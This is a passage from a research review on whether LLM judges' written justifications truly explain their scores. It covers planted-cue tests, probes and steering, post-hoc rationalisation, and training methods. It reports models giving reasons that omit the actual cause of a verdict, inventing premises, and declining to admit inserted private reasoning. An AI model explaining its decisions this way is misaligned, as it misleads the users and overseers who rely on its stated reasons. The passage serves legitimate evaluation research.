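To apply this method to an invoice, a developer would not only correct the date and rescore, but also correct the total and the vendor's name, one at a time, and remove any label naming the generator. If correcting the date hardly changed the score and removing the label raised it, a justification about the date would overstate the date's effect and omit the label's. The planted-cue test can detect only the omission. However, this method takes much more computation, since Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to every version of each question. It can also fail when concepts are correlated, as a line total and an invoice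 total would be.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a cue and still be faithful. A model's answer depends on a vast number of small calculations, so any short explanation has to be selective. Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers who treat an omitted cue as a sign of unfaithfulness are often measuring incompleteness.

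Their experiments used multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When smaller models switched to the hinted answer, their written reasoning did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. The researchers then generated the reasoning many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once was close to 90%, but for the other two small models it stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata, extra attempts made almost no difference for these models, though a larger reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, mentioned such hints more often with more attempts.

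They also tested whether reasoning that never mentioned the hint could still pass on its influence. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the hint's effect has two parts:

direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Here "new reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning helped produce the answer even though it didn't mention the hint that had shaped it. With metadata hints, the direct effect was generally larger.

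This defence does not apply to the justifications that Marioriyad and colleagues collected. Those judges gave their verdicts before writing their justifications, so a label could not have affected the verdict through the justification. The defence could apply to CONSTRUCT, where a label could lower the score by influencing the written reasons, but the user would still not learn about the label.

Repeated attempts don't help much either if the user sees only the justification from the lowest-scoring call. Suppose each of five justifications has an independent 10% chance of mentioning a label. There is a 41% chance that at least one mentions it, but the user still has only a 10% chance of seeing the mention if the lowest-scoring call is no more likely than the others to include it.

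A justification can leave out minor factors without harm. But when swapping two labels reverses a verdict, the labels decided the outcome. If the justification cites the clarity of story 1 before the swap and the clarity of story 2 after it, it leaves out the effect of the labels, which is what a user most needs to know. The judge may well have considered clarity both times, so Zaman and Srivastava are right that the justification need not be a fabrication, but it is still wrong about why that story won.

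### From comparisons to low scores

Most of the evidence on whether judges mention cues comes from choices between two texts. A weak cue can decide a close choice, so a large shift in verdicts does not imply an equally large change in numerical scores. The filename and anchoring experiments used numerical scores and found clear effects, but neither tested whether justifications mentioned the cue. It is therefore uncertain how often the justification for a low score leaves out something that lowered it.

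Developers could measure this in their own pipelines. They would score each output several times with and without a label, to separate its effect from random variation, and then look only at the outputs whose scores the label had lowered:

acknowledgement of drops = justifications shown that mention the label / outputs whose score the label lowered

This avoids counting mentions in cases where the label made no difference. Removing cues such as filenames, author names and old scores from the prompt is simpler than relying on the judge to disclose their influence. Developers can't do the same with citations, length and a confident tone, which are part of the output and some of which may be relevant to its quality.

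## Is the score settled before the justification is written?

CONSTRUCT's judge writes its reasons before its score, but after reading the output and any label or old score in the prompt. If it settles on a score during that reading, the justification may be a post-hoc rationalisation even though it is written first. Adding and removing a cue shows that the cue changed the score, but not when. To find out when, researchers examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing each token. This requires access to the model's internals, so they study models with public weights rather than GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in CONSTRUCT's benchmark.

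### Reading an answer and changing it

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the model's final answer, from its activations. In a simple version, researchers record activations before the model starts reasoning and compare the runs that ended in "yes" with those that ended in "no":

direction = average activation before "yes" − average activation before "no"

The more closely a new activation points in this direction, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". If the probe predicts well on new questions, the activations contain information about the answer.

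The model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Suppose a judge's activations record an invoice's length, and long invoices usually contain more errors. A probe could then predict low scores from length even if the judge's score depended only on the errors.

*Steering* tests whether the information can affect the answer. Researchers alter the activations while the model runs:

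new activation = activation + strength × direction

If steering a model's activations along a direction changes its answer, and equally large changes in random directions have much less effect, that direction can influence the answer. But steering alone does not show that the answer was present early, and a strong intervention may change it through a process the model does not normally use. To claim that an answer was already fixed, researchers need both a probe that finds it before the reasoning starts and steering that shows the direction affects it. Even then, the model may have relied on something else when it ran without steering.

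### Answers that come before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied both techniques to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models reasoned step by step about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible, but did not score another model's work.

The probe used activations from the last token before the reasoning. Its AUROC was above 0.9 for nearly every model on three of the four tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. For questions the models had answered correctly, the researchers also deleted the reasoning or replaced it with a subtly wrong version. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

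| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87% | 88% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Judging social behaviour | 90% | 89% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 78% | 89% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65% | 90% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

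Steering a model towards the wrong answer changed more answers than steering it in random directions did. It also affected the written reasoning. Sometimes the model invented a premise. For example, it stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to justify calling a sentence about him plausible. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

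Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify such texts and checked its consistency on a sample of 200. In the first round, it found 47 with false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 with true premises that did not support it, and 108 with false premises that did not support it. Strong steering makes reasoning incoherent in general, which probably explains many of the 108.

If a judge leans towards a low score before writing its justification, it might support that score with a fault that isn't in the output. This would be more dangerous than giving a score of 0.1 with a justification that lists no faults, because the invented fault could look convincing and a user would be less likely to notice the problem.

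The steering continued through the whole reply, including the final answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have pushed the answer directly instead of changing an earlier commitment. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probe was considerably weaker on three of the four tasks, and steering had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that such models work out their answers largely while reasoning.

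### A readable answer may still change

A probe predicted Gemma's final answers on sport well, yet deleting the reasoning changed about half of them. A good probe is therefore not enough to show that an answer is already settled. The model apparently had relevant information early but needed the text to turn it into an answer. On anachronisms it hardly needed the text, but wrong reasoning still overturned 70% of its answers. A judge might likewise form an early impression that its notes could still overturn, although the impression may also influence what it notes.

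Cox and colleagues think the probes picked up general concepts, such as "impossible" or "unacceptable", from which the answer follows, rather than the answer itself. If a judge's activations likewise marked an invoice date as impossible before it wrote anything, the judge could still be giving the true cause of the low score when it later objects to the date. An early decision undermines the justification only if the decision came from something the justification leaves out, such as a label.

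Probes can also mislead by detecting the word a model is about to write rather than its decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several possible answers and examined correct runs just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One probe of Qwen3.5-4B's activations identified the name about to appear in 96.6% of cases. Another, trained to find the final answer, was right in 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention, but the questions and the type of probe also differed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

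*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. A probe may find the eventual answer early in the reasoning, before the model would give it. The model itself usually settled on the correct answer only near the end.

### Easy cases and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from partway through their reasoning. They used three methods: applying a probe, cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer, and having another model read the text so far.

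On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the reader could tell what the model would answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. A difference near 0 means that they improved together. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its activations even on the harder questions.

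Difficulty also depends on the model. Probes generally found the answer earlier in larger DeepSeek models than in smaller ones. A stronger judge may therefore settle more of its scores before it writes anything.

An invoice date of February 31 is probably an easy case for a current judge, so its score may be low from the outset. Checking that twelve line items add up to the invoice total is harder, and the judge may need to write out the sum before it can score the output. That writing can help judges is also the likeliest reason why many of them became less consistent without explanations in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*

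A model can reason at length without considering the decisive fact. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an open-weight model had to decide how to get to a car wash. In one typical run, it weighed walking speed, the weather and effort, never settled how the car would get there, and recommended walking. Thinking first seemed to reduce such mistakes, but a length limit had cut off many runs before they reached an answer. With a higher limit, the model gave the wrong answer in 85% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording.

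The probability of the verdict token does not show when a judge settled on its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that had to write their reasoning before their verdict, and concluded that the verdict only restates a decision already made in the reasoning. But the verdict token would be just as probable if the judge had settled on the verdict before writing the first sentence.

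Forcing the judge to score early is more informative, and a developer can do it without seeing any activations. The developer has the judge give a score immediately, first with no justification and then with the justification cut off after each sentence. If the score is 0.15 before the first sentence and 0.15 after the last, the justification contributed little. If it starts at 0.85 and drops after the sentence about the total, that sentence probably mattered. Each cut-off point needs several repetitions, and asking early may itself affect the score.

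### What researchers have found inside judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open-weight evaluators and tested 50 of them on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, but probes trained on their activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Shorter answers tend to win on this benchmark, so the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when the training labels were shuffled.

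So a judge that gives the wrong verdict may contain the information needed for the right one. This does not show that the judge identified the better answer and then gave a different verdict, because the probes learned from human labels how to extract a preference that the judge itself may never have extracted.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also altered the activations of 41 judges. The verdict typically began to change when they intervened about 58% of the way through the network's layers, but it became readable only at about 91%. These percentages describe the processing of a single token, so they do not show that the judge decided before writing its reasons. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that the information is present and that activations influence the verdict, but they leave open whether the judge used the information their probes found. When judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric,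 which is closer to CONSTRUCT's task, the probes did no better than the judges' own scores.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant cues affect a judge model internally. Adding a note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10. They found directions in the activations that were associated with such cues. Shifting the activations along these directions lowered the scores of answers without a cue, and shifting them the opposite way largely restored the scores of answers with one. Shifts in random directions had at most about a tenth of the effect.

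This shows that the directions can change scores, but Xu and colleagues do not claim that biased scores normally arise through them. They also estimated the directions only from cases in which the cue had moved the score substantially. In most of their tests the judges gave scores without written reasons, but negative cues still lowered scores when the judges wrote their reasons first.

Developers could also use the activations as a warning of it. Using these directions, Xu and colleagues predicted drops in the score on three new benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) similarly predicted whether a judge would reverse its verdict if two answers swapped places. Their probes reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85, better than a combination of simpler signals that included the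 judge's stated confidence. They recorded the activations after the judge had written its reasons, so the result doesn't show when the judge decided, and they did not test whether the information in the activations affected the verdict.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence of which components a judge uses. The researchers traced how five models produce ratings and found a group of components active both when the model gave a rating from 1 to 5 and when it chose a label such as yes or no. Switching off this group destroyed the ratings. In four of the models, switching it off nearly always damaged factual knowledge less than switching off a random group of the same size.

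Other components turn the result into the requested format, and the models were less reliable at this step. Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers then copied the shared group's activations from a prompt with a top rating into one that should have produced a negative label. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed the label in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. With Gemma 3 27B, it reversed the label in 96.8% of cases on one task but in about 5% or fewer on the others. Feldhus and colleagues blame the formatting components, although the shared group may work differently in different formats.

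This experiment's ratings had no written reasons, but it suggests another way a justification could fail to explain a score. Two of CONSTRUCT's calls might assess a date the same way, yet one returns "Uncertain", which is scored as 0.25, and the other returns a confidence of 45. The first call's justification could describe the fault accurately without explaining why its score was lower.

### Private reasoning and the explanation field

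When a reasoning model acts as the judge, the user usually sees only its "explanation" field, not the private reasoning before it. If the model decided the score during that reasoning, the explanation may leave out what determined it.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested a similar situation with lists. In one example, they asked three reasoning models for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and added an instruction to the models' private reasoning to leave out Einstein. One version gave a plausible reason, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. An extreme version said that he was human and the model hated humans. They then asked the model why Einstein was missing, and counted an answer as an admission only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

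| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Extreme reason admitted | Plausible reason admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The private reasoning clearly affected the lists. But when the models were asked about the lists, their answers often gave other reasons, such as including a range of scientific fields.

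The admission rates may be somewhat low because they may include runs in which the model kept the item and so had no omission to explain. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the number of runs with an insertion, including those in which the model kept the item. Counting these runs would affect DeepSeek-R1's rate most. Some chat software also removes earlier private reasoning from the conversation, so the models might have failed to admit the reason because they could no longer see it. But the reasoning must have stayed visible in at least some runs, because a model would be unlikely to guess that it had left out Einstein because it hated humans.

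A judge writes its explanation immediately after its private reasoning, in the same reply, so the explanation may follow that reasoning more closely than an answer to a later question would. Developers who run an open-weight judge can test this by inserting a sentence into the private reasoning that says the vendor's name looks suspicious and the score should be low. They can then see whether the score falls and whether the explanation mentions the name. If the score falls but the explanation cites the date instead, the private reasoning is the better guide to what lowered the score.

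### Translating activations into words

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues jointly trained one language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. A close match means the description has preserved much of the information. A developer could use such a tool to describe a judge's activations just before it starts writing, and compare the description with the justification.

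A description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

The description may also just retell the text the model has been reading. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models begin their training on summaries of the text preceding each activation. For a judge, the description might only summarize the invoice. But *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result that retelling cannot explain. Three versions of a model, trained to conceal different words, processed the same text, and the descriptions of their activations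 contained three different answers.

Like a probe, even an accurate description shows only what the judge registered, not what lowered the score. If it mentions both the impossible date and the label naming a cheap model, either one may have lowered the score.

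## Is the fault that the justification names really there?

A judge's justification is correct if the fault it names is in the output. Anyone with the source text can check this, even though the cause of the low score may stay hidden in the judge's activations. To check thousands of justifications, researchers have compared them with reasons written by people, errors the researchers planted themselves, and the source text that the judge had to consult.

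### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) compared the justifications of twelve judge models with those of human annotators. Both the judges and the annotators read 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. They chose the better answer or declared a tie on each of five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality), and wrote a reason for each choice.

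A small model then estimated how far each human reason followed from what the judge had written. Justifications scored 36 to 39 out of 100 when the judge agreed with the annotator and 21 to 23 when it disagreed. So the judge's reasons matched the human ones less closely when its verdict was wrong, but a user has no human-written reasons to compare them with.

The researchers therefore also tested whether annotators could infer the judge's verdict from the justification alone, without seeing the question or the answers. Across 390 justifications, annotators inferred the judge's verdict 87% of the time when it was wrong and 85% of the time when it was right. When the judge was wrong, they inferred the verdict that the human annotator had given from only 2% of the justifications. They rarely found reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion (1.8%).

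Part of this result is explained by justifications that state the verdict outright, such as by saying that answer B is better. But when the researchers masked such statements, an automatic check still recovered the wrong verdict about 59% of the time and the human verdict about 23% of the time.

A justification can be coherent, in that it supports the score, and still be wrong about the output. For example, a judge that misreads the date on an invoice as February 21 may write that the output's date of February 12 is wrong and give it a low score. The score follows from the justification, but the output is correct. Checking the reasoning for gaps therefore doesn't show whether the judge read the invoice correctly.

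In this study, "wrong" means only that the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work someone else had reviewed. The judges also declared far fewer ties than the annotators, so some wrong verdicts may rest on a real but minor fault that the annotator didn't think decisive. The 87% is therefore not the share of justifications that name an invented fault.

### Planting an error and looking for it

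When researchers insert an error themselves, they know what a correct justification should name. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a flawed version of each of 2,092 correct answers. The flaw was a made-up fact, a reversed logical relation, an exaggerated claim or a missing necessary condition. Seven judges chose the better answer in each pair and explained their choice in two to four sentences.

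Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked 100 justifications from each judge, all for correct verdicts. A justification passed only if it named the specific error, and failed if it merely called the other answer more accurate or named a different error. Of the 700 justifications, 622 passed, or 89%. A person who reviewed all 78 failures thought ten should have passed, which would raise the figure to 90%. The reviewer could see the model's decisions, which may have encouraged agreement.

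The results varied more between judges on 245 questions that at least one judge had got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the planted error in 44% of the justifications checked and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 92%, but the samples were so small that the uncertainty range for Gemini ran from 11% to 78%. Counting only correct verdicts also makes weak judges look better than they are. GPT-4o-mini named the error in 75% of these cases, but it chose the right answer so rarely that it got both the verdict and the reason right on only about 20% of the questions, compared with about 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

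These figures probably overstate how often a low score comes with a correct reason. The judges could see a correct answer next to the flawed one, whereas CONSTRUCT's judge sees only one output and its source text. More importantly, the test leaves out every case in which a judge rejected the correct answer. When an output with no errors gets a low score, any fault the justification names does not exist. Kumar and colleagues found that such false complaints are common.

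The scoring is also too strict because GPT-4o may have accidentally introduced a second error, and a judge that correctly named that error would fail.

Goh and Mueller could run a version of this test on their existing data. Their benchmark contains the correct value of every field, so they know which fields each generator got wrong. They could count how often the displayed explanation names one of those fields and describes the mistake correctly. They could also count how often it reports a mistake in a correct field, which the planted-error test doesn't measure.

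### A true complaint that misses the main fault

A justification can name a real fault and still omit the most serious one. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, found signs of this in the grading of 3,041 answers that computer science students at a Spanish university wrote for their regular assessments. Three models graded each answer, using the instructor's ideal answer as a reference. Their scores correlated fairly well with the instructor's, at 0.79 to 0.82, but their comments differed in emphasis.

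| Comments that point out | Instructor | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 77.7% | 88.5% | 60.3% | 63.1% |
| A misunderstanding | 15.0% | 7.4% | 4.8% | 6.0% |

The gap was widest for the worst answers. For answers the instructor scored 0 to 2 out of 10, 31.5% of the instructor's comments pointed out a misunderstanding, compared with 5% to 7% of the models' comments. If a student confuses two kinds of software test and also omits a third, a model may well write only that the third is missing. That comment is correct, but a student who acts on it will still confuse the other two.

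The counts are rough. The researchers sorted the comments by searching for word patterns such as "confus" and "incorrect", so they missed misunderstandings described in other words. The instructor wrote about 59 words per comment and the models only 23 to 28, which left the models less room for a second point. Nobody checked whether each misunderstanding a comment described was in the answer.

Models can struggle to spot omissions. In the planted-error test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on the difficult questions, at 89.7%, but chose correctly in only 59.2% of the cases where the flawed answer left out a necessary condition. The grading models could check a student's answer against the ideal one, and a missing topic is easier to spot than a missing qualification in an otherwise good paragraph. CONSTRUCT's judge has a list of fields to fill, so an empty field should be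 among the easiest faults for it to name correctly.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

People often give several reasons for preferring one answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of these a judge also finds. They took human reviews of pairs of answers and had GPT-5 split each review into separate, specific points, keeping the cases with three to seven points. Each judge had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before its verdict. Another model matched the two lists, using each reason at most once so that a single vague remark could not count as several matches. It could also award partial credit. The result is called *rationale consistency*:

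rationale consistency = credit for matched human reasons / number of human reasons

This is averaged over all the comparisons. Even the best of 19 models reached only about 0.4.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the reviewer took to mean characters. The reviewer preferred answer B because answer A never named the product, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and made three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose B too but made none of them. It praised B's emoji and its heading, which described the text as under 100 characters, without checking either answer's length. Across the whole test, the two models chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

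A true reason doesn't count toward a judge's consistency score if the human reviewer didn't mention it, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the judge's reasons are false. And if a judge may list only five reasons and the reviewer gave seven, even a perfect judge can score no more than 5/7, or 0.71. The measure is better for ranking judges than for estimating how often any of them is wrong.

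In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted the correct verdicts that judge models justified with unsound reasons. They had Gemini 3 Pro identify the decisive points in a reference justification and reject any judge's justification that missed them. The table shows the results for two sets of comparisons.

| Judge | Right verdicts, HelpSteer3 | Of these, wrong reasons | Right verdicts, RewardBench 2 | Of these, wrong reasons |
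|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 92.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% | 93.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 90.6% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 88.5% | 36.7% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge's explanations are correct, because the judges' accuracy differs by a few points while their share of wrong reasons differs by a factor of ten or more. Thinking before the verdict reduced the share of wrong reasons for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking.

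Gemini 3 Pro's own figures deserve little weight, because it also wrote the reference justifications and checked the judges' justifications against them. For HelpSteer3, it wrote the references by merging several people's reviews. For RewardBench 2, it had only the correct verdict and had to supply the reasons, so the references were post-hoc rationalisations. A judge that gave a different but valid reason would fail the check. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it small, since other strong models rarely failed.

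### Training judges to give better reasons

Developers also use judges' verdicts as the reward for training other models, which learn to write what the judge prefers. A judge with bad reasons can spoil this training even if its verdicts look accurate. Lai and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 8B with two of the judges in the table, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, which are about equally accurate. The copy trained with Qwen3 14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even though its reward kept rising.

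Judge models usually learn from verdicts alone, which can make their reasons worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, such training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Three methods are meant to prevent this by rewarding the reasons as well as the verdicts.

**Matching human reasons.** Wang and colleagues multiply a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

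reward = score for reasons × score for verdict

The verdict scores 1 if it agrees with the human one and 0 otherwise. The score for the reasons is higher when the matched ones come early in the list. Suppose the human reviewer gave four reasons, and the first and third on the judge's list match two of them. At the first match, one out of one reason so far matches (1/1), and at the second, two out of three do (2/3). The score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the matches had come third and fourth, it would have been (1/3 + 2/4) / 4, or 0.21.

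R-Align gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and a checking model finds the decisive points of the reference justification in the judge's text, and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues used GPT-OSS 120B as the checker during training because Gemini 3 Pro would have cost too much.

**Auditing the argument.** Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, introduced DECERT, which needs no reference justification. It gives each justification three scores between 0 and 1:

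- *Soundness* measures whether the cited evidence supports each claim and whether the conclusions follow. A false premise lowers the score of everything built on it.
- *Coverage* measures how many of the important issues the justification addresses. A separate model lists up to six issues without seeing the justification.
- *Decision support* measures whether the claims that survive the check are enough to justify the verdict, even on the least favourable reading.

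quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

If the scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the quality is 0.43, while an ordinary average would be 0.63. A justification thus can't make up for a conclusion that doesn't follow by being accurate and thorough. DECERT then combines quality with the verdict, which counts 1 if right and 0 if wrong:

total = (verdict + λ × quality) / (1 + λ)

Because λ is between 0 and 1, a right verdict always ranks above a wrong one. During training, DECERT uses the total to rank eight sample judgments of each pair, not as a reward. The judge learns to imitate the best judgments and to prefer them to the worst. When all eight verdicts are right, the ranking depends only on the quality of the reasons.

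The table compares each method with training on verdicts alone.

| Method | Judge | Measure | Verdicts only | Reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching human reasons | Qwen3 14B | Accuracy on JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Matching human reasons | Qwen3 30B | Accuracy on JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| R-Align | Qwen3 14B | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| R-Align | Qwen3 14B | Right verdicts with wrong reasons | 46.9% | 29.2% |
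| DECERT | Qwen3 8B | JudgeBench, right in both orders | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| DECERT | Llama 3.1 8B | JudgeBench, right in both orders | 39.1% | 42.6% |

The JudgeBench figures for DECERT are lower partly because a judge had to choose correctly whichever answer came first.

The reasons improved too. Training to match human reasons raised rationale consistency from 0.21 to 0.37 on reviews like those used in training, but only from 0.17 to 0.25 on creative writing, barely above the untrained model's 0.24. DECERT raised a similar measure from 0.21 to 0.26 without using human reasons. It also reduced the share of conclusions that didn't follow from their premises, from 21.5% to 3.3%. Unsupported claims that one answer was more correct remained common, at 25%.

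### Do the better reasons produce the verdict?

All three methods reward reasons that accompany a right verdict and are either sound or similar to accepted ones, but none requires the reasons to have caused the verdict. Suppose a judge always prefers the answer labelled as an expert's, and that answer is usually better. If the judge has also learned to list the other answer's real errors, it earns full marks under all three methods with justifications that are correct but unfaithful.

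DECERT's decision support score comes closest to testing whether the stated reasons led to the verdict, but it measures whether the verdict follows logically from them. Reasons can logically support a verdict that was reached before they were written.

In one of their trials, Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge only for its reasons, and it learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. The reward therefore has to cover both the reasons and the verdict.

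There is some indirect evidence on the other side. Rewarding the reasons also made verdicts up to nine points more accurate on comparisons the judges had not trained on. These judges write their reasons first, so the most likely explanation is that better reasons helped them decide. But the training changed the whole model, and it may have improved how the model reads the answers, which affects both the reasons and the verdict.

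Sun and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, for example by removing an error, and checked whether the justification changed too. Llama updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases before training with DECERT and 88.9% afterwards. It repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34.0% of cases before training and 11.1% afterwards. Qwen3 8B's update rate rose from 87.2% to 93.4%.

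This shows that the justifications depend on the answers, as correct ones must, but not that the verdicts depend on the justifications. Sun and colleagues say they have not established faithfulness. To test it, a researcher could take the same judge before and after training, edit its list of errors as Terentowicz and colleagues did, and see whether the verdict follows the edits more closely after training. Adding a misleading label would show whether the trained judge has stopped relying on labels or has only become better at writing justifications that don't mention them. The published experiments on the three methods include neither test.

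### Warning signs in the judge's analysis

If readers can't tell a wrong verdict from a coherent justification, software might still pick up traces that they miss. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, tried to predict a judge's mistakes from the analysis it had already written, without another model call. Their judges checked claims against a source text, which is closer to CONSTRUCT's task than choosing between two answers. VERDI measures:

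- the share of steps whose conclusions agree with the final verdict
- how one-sided the findings on the individual claims are
- the share of quoted text that really appears in the source
- surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of words like "not"

A simple statistical model combines these to estimate whether the verdict is right. The table gives its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, for GPT-5.4-mini and CONSTRUCT's judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

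| Test set | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Claims checked against Wikipedia (FEVER) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The probability that GPT-4.1-mini assigned to its own verdict was nearly always above 0.999, which made it useless by comparison, scoring 0.37 to 0.52. In a system at Indeed, the job-search company where the researchers work, flagging 18% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on three factual criteria caught 71% to 88% of the errors. The researchers chose the best threshold for each criterion, so results on new data may be somewhat worse.

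The method works less well where the analysis is coherent. In 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the steps in the analysis agreed with the verdict. The judge had misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from that misreading, as in the wrong verdicts Mikhailov and colleagues collected. In a separate comparison on FEVER, agreement between steps and verdict by itself scored 0.53, barely better than chance, while the surface features scored 0.69. Much of the prediction therefore seems to come from the judge's wording. The researchers also found that surface features did not carry over well to other kinds of task.

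VERDI can also place too little confidence in a correct low score. In one of the paper's examples, a judge checks three claims about a job applicant, confirms two and finds that the third is made up. It rightly rejects the text, since one invention is enough, but VERDI gives the verdict only moderate confidence because the findings are mixed. A low score for an invoice with one wrong date and six correct fields would look just as doubtful, although it would be entirely justified.

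VERDI also predicts whether the verdict is wrong, not whether the justification names a real fault. A judge can rightly reject an invoice because of its total but blame the date in its justification. The check on quotations is more useful for catching this. If the justification quotes a date that appears nowhere in the invoice, that quotation is false, and a pipeline can detect this with a text search before showing the justification to anyone.

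## Can a person act on the justification?

A user who reads in a justification that an invoice date is impossible must decide whether the output is wrong and what to change. If the date is impossible, the output is wrong. But the user may not know everything to change, because other faults may also be keeping the score low.

### True reasons that don't help

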